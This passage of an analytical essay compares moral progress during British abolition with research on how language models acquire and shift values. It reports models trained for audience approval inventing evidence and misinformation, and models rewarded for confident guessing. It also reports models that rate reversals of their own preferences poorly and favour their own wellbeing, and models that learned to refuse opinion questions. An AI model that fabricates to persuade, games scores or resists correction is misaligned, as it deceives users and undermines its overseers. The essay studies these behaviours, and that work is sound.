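An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A rule earns 10 landowners 100 each and costs 1,000 labourers 5 each. If everyone counts equally, the rule does 5,000 of harm for 1,000 of benefit, so it is wrong by Railton's standard. But the labourers are scattered and closely watched, so they can turn only a tenth of their losses into political pressure, while the landowners can turn all of their gains into pressure. The labourers exert 500 against the landowners' 1,000, and the rule survives. If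 the labourers organize well enough to turn more than a fifth of their losses into pressure, they win, even though the rule is no more harmful than before.

Some groups will never reach that threshold alone. Railton mentions children and future generations, who depend on other people identifying with them. He also mentions people who were brought up not to want what would be good for them, and so don't feel deprived.

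Free riders pose a different problem. Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it suits him, and Railton concedes that such a man may know he is unjust and have no reason of his own to stop. Discontent may harm a society as a whole while each person who profits from the injustice loses nothing by continuing, because one person's restraint hardly affects what the others do. A planter who freed his own slaves would have borne the whole cost himself without ending slavery.

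Neil Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, objects that discontent does not measure injustice. A rich country's lawmakers might consider only high earners but pass laws that happen to give everyone what they need. The country would treat people unequally, yet nobody would riot. A scrupulously fair government that cannot satisfy everyone may still face unrest. Sinclair concludes that unmet interests explain the unrest, and wrongness adds nothing to the explanation. Even if Railton can answer this objection about explanation, it makes discontent a poor guide to which norms need correcting. People who are about to lose an unjust advantage can also be very discontented.

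Railton expects the mechanism to produce at most an uneven trend towards including groups that can mobilize. He expects slow progress on some questions, including slavery, and points out that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. These qualifications make his theory more believable but also harder to test, because it is consistent with both a society that corrects itself and one that doesn't. The details of abolition are therefore more useful for testing it than the bare fact that abolition happened.

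### Why the movement began so late

Enslaved people had resisted slavery for as long as it had existed. Yet the historian Christopher Brown argues on the 80,000 Hours podcast that no civilization produced a lasting movement against slavery before Britain did in the eighteenth century. If discontent were enough to correct the norm, such movements should have arisen many times. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. A small group formed in those circumstances in the late 1780s to persuade the authorities to abolish the slave trade.

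The campaign then spread very quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures showing life on the plantations, petitions to Parliament from across the country, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that drew people from different social and religious groups. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the movement for some years. Activists at home and resistance by enslaved people in the colonies revived it, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

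Part of this fits Railton's account well. The people whose interests the law ignored made trouble, and their allies pressed Parliament to change it. But the account doesn't explain why they had allies. Few of the families who gave up sugar had interests of their own at stake in the Caribbean, so they must have cared about strangers, or come to care about them, before other people's discontent could move them. Railton recognizes that people come to count others' interests among their own, but says little about how.

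Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has made abolition her main example of moral progress, puts more weight on argument and confrontation. Her *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) builds on the pragmatist idea that people can test moral principles by living by them. She argues that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results. Slaveholding societies excluded enslaved people, who could have told them the most. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) notes that preachers once praised slavery in their sermons, so private reflection and religious instruction could easily confirm the bias.

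Newton's life supports her view. His years at sea gave him ample evidence of what the slave trade did, but he came to regard it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. In his case, other people's condemnation seems to have changed his mind when direct experience of the consequences had not. The correction therefore came from disapproval rather than measured results, and it depended on his critics having better values than he did.

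A less flattering explanation of abolition is that Britain gave up slavery once the West Indies had served their economic purpose, as Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). If he was right, Parliament may only have noticed that slavery was no longer profitable, much as the shop's sales agent gave up deception when returns became too costly. The historian Seymour Drescher disputes this. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he argues that the British slave system was still expanding when Parliament passed the 1807 Act, and that Britain had the chance to take over nearly the whole slave trade. The islands' share of British overseas trade began its long decline well after Parliament had cut off the supply of new captives.

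### Free labour's results

Abolitionists made economic as well as moral arguments. *The Benefits of Free Labor* (2023) examines how they turned the advantages of free labour into a compelling argument against slavery. Adam Smith had maintained that people who work for their own gain work better than slaves, which implied that emancipation would cost little and might even be profitable. The case for emancipation therefore included a prediction, and people at the time described emancipation as a trial. Gabriel (2023), in *Jubilee's Experiment*, traces the idea of a "mighty experiment", and in 1853 the Westminster Review was still discussing England's "great philanthropic experiment".

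Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment* recounts this trial. According to *Free to Do What?*, Guelzo's review of the book, the 1833 settlement abolished slavery at once but required most of the freed people to serve "apprenticeships" before they were fully free. Parliament granted the slave owners an unprecedented £20 million in compensation, which it planned to raise through higher tariffs on colonial sugar. The freed people bitterly resented apprenticeship. By 1837 British campaigners had made it their new target, and it ended the following year.

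The economic prediction failed. Sugar production in the islands fell by more than 35%, and the price in British shops rose sharply. Many freed people preferred growing food on their own plots to cutting cane for wages. Free-traders in Parliament then removed the tariffs that protected the islands' sugar, which nearly destroyed the industry and made slave-grown sugar from Cuba attractive to buyers. By the 1850s, slaveholders elsewhere in the Americas were happily citing the British experiment as a colossal failure.

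Whether emancipation was a failure depends on what the experiment was supposed to test. Sugar export figures do not measure the hardship of the work. If people left the cane fields as soon as nobody could force them to stay, that is good evidence of how much they had disliked being there, and by Railton's standard their relief counts as much as anyone's profit. Anderson likewise stresses that freed people contested employers' terms of work, and that these disputes shaped how societies came to understand freedom. A planter and a freed labourer could have agreed on every sugar export figure and still disagreed about whether emancipation had worked.

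Still, slavery looked better in the figures officials collected most carefully. If Parliament had adjusted policy according to sugar output, it would have brought back forced labour. It did not, and Drescher's explanation, in Guelzo's summary, is that emancipation had been more a "matter of national honour" than an economic calculation. Committed abolitionists regarded the losses as temporary and thought Britain was morally obliged to bear them. Drescher also thinks their confidence nearly destroyed the cause, since the results embarrassed everyone who had promised prosperity.

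National honour is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Restoring slavery would have meant using force against a large population that had experienced freedom, and Parliament would have had to explain why it had just granted £20 million to end slavery. But neither reason is evidence that the economic results had supported abolition.

### Facts, interests and final values

The campaign changed what people in Britain believed. In the mid-eighteenth century, Drescher writes, the slave trade was considered a necessary and stabilizing part of the Atlantic economy, and most Britons would never see a plantation. Someone who already hated cruelty could learn from a pamphlet what sugar production involved and turn against it without acquiring any new final value. She would be like the river warden who already believed that all pain matters and then read that trout feel pain. Much of the change in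 public opinion may have happened this way.

New facts cannot explain all of the change in moral views, because John Newton, a former slave trader, had known the facts for years before he opposed the trade. Some beliefs also changed without becoming more accurate. The claim that free labour would produce more sugar helped the abolitionists, but it was false, at least for the British West Indies in the decades after emancipation. Experience exposed the error within a few years, faster than psychologists have corrected many failed findings, and the correction strengthened the case for slavery.

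The interests of powerful people changed mainly because Parliament changed them. The £20 million gave slave owners a reason to accept a law they could otherwise have kept fighting. Parliament paid the owners rather than the people they had enslaved, though by Railton's standard the enslaved people had a much stronger claim. This is to be expected if political pressure depends on a group's ability to make trouble as well as on how badly others have treated it.

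The evidence that Britain's final values changed is that it was willing to pay for emancipation, through both compensation and higher sugar prices. Honesty would likewise have cost the hypothetical shop money in its clearance sale. Britain kept emancipation in place even after the promised benefits failed to appear, so at least some of its citizens must have wanted to end slavery for its own sake, or to protect a reputation they valued highly. The historical record makes it hard to tell these motives apart, because concern for enslaved people and concern for national honour would both have led Britain to refuse to bring slavery back.

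Many Britons had evidently stopped thinking that one person may own another, but it seems far fewer had come to count a Jamaican labourer's interests equally with their own, as Railton's standard requires. If more had, Britain might have treated the people it freed differently. Planters brought in Chinese and Indian labourers to replace freed people who would not work on their terms. Parliament opened the British market to slave-grown Cuban sugar, about two generations after families had given up sugar in protest at slavery. After an uprising at Morant Bay in Jamaica in 1865, Guelzo writes, the West Indian islands lost their own legislatures.

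Values did improve by that standard, and experience contributed. But the improvement took centuries to start, and then more than forty years of campaigning to reach the 1833 Act. It came much more through revolts, petitions and arguments than through measured results. Generalizing from one country would also be rash, because Brown may be right that the movement could easily not have happened.

### Did evolution select moral beliefs for their truth?

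All of this assumes the abolitionists were right, and that the feelings they appealed to are a reasonable guide to what is right. Rottschaefer discusses John Woolman, an American Quaker whose unease about slavery led to long conversations in his community and eventually helped turn it against the practice. He suggests Woolman's empathy worked like a detector, picking up a moral problem that others had missed. He also thinks empathy is a product of evolution, which invites an objection.

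Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the objection with a case in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. In the evolutionary argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It strongly shaped our values, and it favoured those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true. If so, our values are unjustified, even if some happen to be correct.

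Narrower versions of the argument attack only some values, such as caring less about outsiders. People probably evolved this bias because it helped their own groups compete, so a planter who felt that an African's suffering mattered less than an Englishman's should have distrusted the feeling. This seems to help the abolitionists, but empathy and a sense of fairness may also have evolved, because they helped people cooperate. If so, the argument counts equally against Woolman's unease. We need some reason besides their origins to keep one feeling and discard the other.

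Railton can reply better than most, at least about Lonnie. Creatures that felt well when dehydrated would have left few descendants, so selection for survival makes Lonnie's nausea a fair guide to his interests. Railton adds that such feelings may mislead people in surroundings unlike those in which they evolved. But evolution provides no similar support for the principle that everyone's interests count equally. Railton put that principle into his definition of moral rightness rather than deriving it from experience, and he acknowledges that nobody can prove a definition.

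Another reply is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Evolution would then have shaped both the truths and the beliefs, so the two could match without coincidence. Dale and Saad doubt that this removes the problem entirely, because the reply is itself a theory about morality, and evolution may have influenced which theories of morality people find convincing. The reply also makes it harder to describe the abolitionists' victory as a correction, unless moral truths depend on the attitudes people would have after fuller reflection.

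Dale and Saad mainly worry about how an AI might respond to such arguments. A capable AI will know that people chose its values, that evolution shaped those people, and that they often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth, so it would be much like someone who has found out about the pill. If it first meets the argument after training, it may abandon values its developers thought were secure. Training it to respond to such arguments is also risky, because an AI that learns to distrust favouring one's own group might also reject the special concern people have for their friends and families.

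They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, since people can correct an overcautious system later but may not survive a powerful one that has changed for the worse. They suggest, as one way to do this, a parliament of AI models with different moral outlooks that can act only when all or a large majority of its members agree. If an argument corrupted some of the members, the parliament would then usually not act.

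Inaction is safest when existing values are roughly right. Britain's Parliament left slavery in place for more than four decades after the campaign against the slave trade began, and people on the plantations suffered throughout. An AI parliament would have the same fault if all its members began with the same value error, because a sound argument against that error would have to persuade nearly all of them before anything changed.

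## Values that language models take from training data and what later training changes

Researchers can rerun a language model's training with different data to find out what changes its values, which historians cannot do with the campaign against slavery. Researchers can also save copies of the model throughout training and ask each copy the same questions. In *Value Drifts*, Mehar Bhatia and six co-authors used both methods on the stages after pretraining to find out when and why a model's opinions on subjects such as immigration change.

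### Opinions on 550 questions

The researchers started with 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries. They removed purely factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, and kept 50 prompts on each of 11 topics, including abortion, climate change and the death penalty.

Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The study defined the saved copy's value on each topic as the average of these estimates, such as 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose. Two authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

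Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers over a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the number comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the change was essentially complete after a tenth of the stage.

Neither measure depends on which stance is right, so the study can show what moves a model's opinions but not whether they improve.

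### Examples set the stance

The researchers used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, openly available models from Meta and Alibaba with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They first compared supervised fine-tuning on two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that another OpenAI model wrote.

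Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, and the direction depended on the dataset. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama's neutral score on immigration had risen by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. After training on Alpaca, its neutral score had risen by 0.01 and its support score by 0.15. The models learned these stances from examples compiled mainly to teach them to follow instructions. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant conversations were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive.

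In 62% of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined, the model was neutral only because it refused to answer the question. It gave a balanced answer in the other 38%. GPT-3.5 tended to decline such questions, so models that imitated it learned to decline them too.

The researchers then applied preference optimization, using two standard collections of paired answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three training algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO. Most of their results fit their report of "minimal to no value drift", but some don't. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. These shifts are not minimal, though they are smaller than the largest ones from fine-tuning.

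### Why a comparison can leave a value untouched

The usual explanation for such small shifts would be that preference optimization is a weak method. Bhatia's team suspected the data instead, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a rater gives each answer about immigration a score

r = v·s + c·k,

where s is +1 if the answer supports immigration and −1 if it opposes it, and k measures how clear the answer is. The number v represents how much the rater favours immigration, and c how much she cares about clarity. Preference optimization commonly assumes that the probability of her choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, which is

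v(s_A − s_B) + c(k_A − k_B).

If both answers support immigration, s_A − s_B is zero and v has no effect on the choice. A rater who wants open borders and one who wants them closed will both choose the clearer answer, so the algorithm cannot tell from any number of such choices which rater made them. This kind of feedback cannot correct a value on which the compared answers agree, however wise the raters are.

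Researchers compared the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in the standard collections and found very little difference in most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

Training on clearer or warmer answers can still shift the model's stance as a side effect, because it changes the same parameters that produce the model's opinions. This may explain the shifts on climate change. But such a side effect need not go in the direction the raters would have chosen.

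### Pairs that disagree

To test their explanation, the researchers built the missing difference into the data. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a larger model write two answers to each, one supporting the position in question and one opposing it. In one set of training runs they labelled the supporting answers as preferred, and in the other they labelled the opposing ones. These are the results for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat:

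| Change in the preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support preferred | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, opposition preferred | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support preferred | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, opposition preferred | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Training with DPO made the same model a firm supporter or a firm opponent of abortion, depending only on which answers were labeled as preferred. Later training can therefore change an opinion greatly, in either direction, if the compared answers differ on it. Whether the change is a correction depends entirely on the people who choose the labels.

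The researchers attribute the differences between the algorithms to their design. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and reducing the penalty allowed larger shifts. SimPO trains the model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one by a fixed margin, and has little further effect once the model reaches that margin. DPO also compares the model with its fine-tuned version, but strongly amplifies a preferred stance that the fine-tuned version was already fairly likely to express.

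This explanation may be incomplete, because the researchers followed common practice for each algorithm and gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. A higher learning rate makes each training step change the parameters more, which may account for some of DPO's advantage. The main finding still holds, because DPO also moved stances only modestly on the standard pairs, where its largest shift on the three topics reported in detail was 0.13.

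PPO seems to change a model's stance only slightly, but this also depends on the model that training starts from. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the appendix reports that PPO reduced support for climate action by 0.41 when the preferred answers opposed it. The appendix gives exactly the same drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen across all topics, so one set is probably a copying error. PPO still considerably changed the stance of whichever model the figures belong to.

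The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. According to a footnote in *Value Drifts*, Engels and colleagues have since reported a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, which suggests that fine-tuning is important in larger models too.

A stance is also an imperfect measure of a value. The hypothetical sales agent, for example, could write a good essay on honesty and still mislead its customers. Because training on WildChat had led the models to refuse, part of the large shift on abortion may be the models learning to answer the question at all.

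### What pretraining contributes

Bhatia's team did not study pretraining, which may already have given the models values that fine-tuning then brought out or hid. Testing this requires training models from scratch on different text, which is expensive, so researchers have mostly used small models.

Minder and colleagues tested whether it matters how early in training a model is exposed to the values its designers want it to have. They had an existing model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, based on a constitution, which is a written set of principles for the assistant. One new model, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on the comments throughout pretraining. A second was trained on the same comments only near the end of pretraining, and a third was trained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned all three identically.

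The researchers tested them on dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 or 19 percentage points less often than the other two. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. In an earlier experiment with smaller models and less text, the differences on the dilemmas were only 2 to 4 points, so the benefit of starting early may grow with scale.

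Some of these values persisted even when later training omitted them. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model pretrained on the article still cited it, on average 21% as often as after the full fine-tuning, while the model trained without the comments never did.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of fine-tuning examples about safety from 0% to 60%. Raising the share made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting help with harmful requests, but hardly changed their responses to the dilemmas. This result is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". The added examples dealt with harmful requests, not with dilemmas like the one about the drug trial, so they may have failed for the same reason as UltraFeedback's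 pairs. Training aimed directly at the dilemmas might have worked, as DPO did on abortion. The models were also trained without preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

The effect of early values also depended on later training. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples were written in the same voice and outlook as the comments. Further training on chemistry lessons then weakened the values of every model, though the ones that had started early still did better than the others. Mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

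### When the text is about AI

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI cut it only to 31%, and adding stories about badly behaved AI instead raised it to 51%. After fine-tuning and preference optimization, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, while the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI remained at 9%.

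After this later training, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn a bad behaviour clearly before later training can target it. If so, removing all cruelty from pretraining text might not produce a kinder model. Minder and colleagues, discussing an early version of their work, likewise reported no clear safety benefit from filtering out harmful documents.

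The two groups found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as documents spread throughout, with a final misalignment rate of 15% compared with 13%. Minder and colleagues found that late comments did not improve responses to the dilemmas. This may be because Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the test questions, so a late reminder was enough, whereas the dilemmas required a model to apply its principles to less familiar situations. Nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same model.

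OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on the documents that Tice and colleagues had published, and then gave it reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. Training on stories about good AI rather than bad AI made no substantial difference on realistic tests. More surprisingly, scores on nearly all the conversational tests improved during the reinforcement learning, although this stage included no safety training. The cause is unclear. Better reasoning may have improved the model's values, or only its ability to work out what a test measures.

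Later training can also weaken a value even if nothing in the training data opposes it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave models a concern for animals near the end of pretraining, then trained them further on either general helpfulness or computer programming. The models trained on programming scored 32 percentage points higher than those trained on helpfulness on English questions about animals, and 26 points higher on questions in other languages. Helpfulness training presumably affects how a model discusses animals more than programming training does. Judged by what the designers intended, the helpfulness training created a value error, and comparing two answers equally indifferent to animals would not have corrected it.

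### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

A model's opinions on immigration and abortion might not amount to values, since its answers could depend on phrasing or contradict each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such contradictions in 23 language models. The researchers asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any habit of choosing the first.

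The larger models' preferences were highly consistent. In less than 1% of the samples did a model prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers could therefore assign each outcome a utility that predicted most of a model's choices, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies pretrain on much of the same text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and later training could have contributed. Models can also become similar by learning from one another's answers, as when Llama and Qwen learned GPT-3.5's habit of refusing from WildChat.

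Some of the preferences were morally objectionable. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to the results, U(N) = a·ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. Setting the utilities for two countries equal shows how many lives in one the model treats as worth a single life in the other. GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American lives, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny favouring any country.

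Almost any developer would consider these serious value errors, but the method makes them look more precise than they are. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest error in measuring the utilities could change the headline figure a great deal. If a is 0.5, a utility gap of 1.15 between two countries corresponds to a ratio of e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten lives to one. Half that gap corresponds to about three to one.

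Forcing the model to answer A or B is a bigger problem. Someone who believes that all lives count equally would want to answer "neither", but the test did not allow that. A model with the same belief would still have to pick a letter, and a slight association from its training text could decide the choice every time. The model would then show a consistent ranking that it might never act on if it were free to refuse. However, a hospital or an army might one day ask a model to make this kind of forced choice, and then the bias would matter whether or not it counts as a value.

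Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities predicted open-ended answers, for example by asking which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. The utilities evidently influence more than multiple-choice answers, but they leave many answers unexplained, and the test measured only what the models said they would do.

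Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, much as Bensinger's agent refuses the pill that would change what it wants. The models could not act on these ratings, and the researchers do not take them as evidence that current models resist retraining. In fact, they trained one model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. As with abortion, the new preferences came from whoever the researchers chose to imitate.

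### False beliefs from the same text

A language model learns its opinions from text that also contains superstitions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later training, using preference optimization and similar methods, made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions, but they do not estimate how many remain.

A rater who knows that breaking a mirror doesn't bring seven years of bad luck prefers the answer that leaves the superstition out. Training doesn't test the superstition against real events, so this is not an example of reality correcting beliefs while leaving values alone. The correction works in the same way as a correction to the model's stance on immigration, and it has the same weakness. If both answers repeat a misconception, or if the raters believe it themselves, the comparison will not remove it.

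At this stage, factual errors are still easier to correct than mistaken values. People who disagree about immigration will mostly agree on simple factual questions, so their ratings of factual answers tend to match. The people who build preference data also look for factual errors. UltraFeedback scores answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, but not for their stance on abortion. Its pairs are therefore more likely to differ in accuracy than in values.

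Errors about obscure facts are harder to correct than popular superstitions. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Training had no popular myth about his birthday to remove. The model needed to answer "I don't know," which the usual way of grading models discourages.

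Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

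They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess then earns an average of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a random birthday loses almost nine points on average. A model that wants a high score now has to pay attention to how sure it is.

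Earlier research cited by Kalai and colleagues found that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answers are likely to be correct. If a model has good reason to doubt a birthday but states it confidently anyway, it has a false belief and also gives too little weight to admitting doubt, by the standard of designers who wanted honesty. The feedback bears on this value error, unlike the stances in UltraFeedback, but it rewards the error, as the shop's profits rewarded the misleading sales pitch.

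Later training can even reduce one kind of accuracy that a model gains in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched how often it was right less closely.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests for invented facts. A developer whose model guesses less may do well on a new honesty test, but will still fall behind on the popular leaderboards that reward guessing.

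## Models rewarded by customers, voters and users

Developers often pay raters to compare a model's answers, or have another model compare them. They can also use the judgments of the people the model has to win over, such as customers choosing between two sales pitches or users pressing a thumbs-up button. In principle, this feedback could correct a bad value, because a customer who recognizes a lie can object to it. Researchers have rewarded models for the approval of simulated customers, voters and jurors, and in 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on its users' ratings.

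### Twenty simulated judges

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave three writing tasks to two openly available models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models turned Amazon descriptions of electronic goods into sales pitches, biographies of congressional candidates into campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source in every task.

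A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 characters chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20. The characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each commented on the two versions, then picked the one to buy, vote for or like. They saw only the finished texts, so they couldn't check claims against a source.

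El and Zou used these choices in two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and discards the other version. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. The excess win rate is the percentage of contests that a trained model won against its untrained self, minus 50. To look for harm, they had GPT-4o check every text for specific faults. These are the results for text feedback:

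| Fault | Model | Texts with the fault, before | After | Relative change | Excess win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 0.5 |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 5.9 |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% | 3.0 |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% | 4.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 3.0 |
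| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | 4.9 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.5 |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | 2.4 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 7.5 |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% | 2.4 |

The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, while the posts became clearly more popular. A post counts as disinformation if it contains any number that does not appear in the source. One article, for example, reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80.

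Half of the other eight increases amount to only three or four texts each. The 39.6% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches is about four more pitches in 1,024, and when GPT-4o checked the trained model three times, it got rates of 0.98%, 1.46% and 1.37%. Qwen's sales also improved by almost nothing, with an excess win rate of half a point, while Llama gained far more sales with a smaller rise in misrepresentation. This is hard to see in the paper's best-known figures, which pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the rise came from Llama with text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

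Llama's social media posts are the main exception. They became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so they didn't need more false claims to win more approval. El and Zou do not explain the fall. The two models' disinformation rates started far apart and both ended near 5%. Text feedback might have moved both models towards a common style with a similar amount of numerical detail. An audience that can't tell a real death toll from an invented one could well prefer that style without preferring false claims.

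Some of these faults are value errors by one standard but not by another. A pitch that contradicts its product description is not what the designers asked for. Populist language is a less clear case, because a candidate running against the establishment may want a speech that promises to "fight for the people", one of the phrases GPT-4o looked for.

### How far the simulation carries over

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again won more contests, by a larger average margin than before. Misleading pitches increased by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%, so the harms depend partly on who does the judging.

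Real people also tended to prefer the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

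This check shows that the persuasion carried over, but not that the deception did. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. People must have preferred most of the others for their style or emphasis. El and Zou did not run a human check on campaign speeches or social media posts, where the models invented more.

The participants also never bought anything. In the invented shop, returned goods eventually made deception unprofitable. In this experiment, one trained pitch claimed that a smartwatch case was silicone, with no basis in the product description, but nobody received the case and discovered that it wasn't. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications using outside knowledge. This would help more with well-known products than with obscure ones.

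### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

The silicone claim could be a belief error, if the model thought the case was silicone, or a value error, if it added the word because "silicone" helps sell watch cases. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tried to tell these two kinds of error apart using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A second model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

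After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller prosecutor, with 4 billion parameters, raised a sceptical juror's probability by an average of 0.86, compared with 0.49 before training. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. These changes are much larger than El and Zou found, probably in part because the training was more intensive.

When Wei and colleagues compared thousands of speeches, allowing for the strength of each case, the tactics most closely associated with a persuaded juror included logical arguments as well as false information and misrepresentation. If the reward depends only on the juror's final opinion, honest and dishonest ways of changing that opinion earn the same reward, and training can reinforce whichever the model finds first.

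Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutor whether claims it had invented were true. It sometimes recognized the invention and sometimes accepted the claim as a fact of the case. It made more mistakes when asked in the middle of its own argument. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, yet the prosecutor became worse at recognizing them. Rewarding persuasion had therefore made it less accurate about the evidence as well as less honest with the juror.

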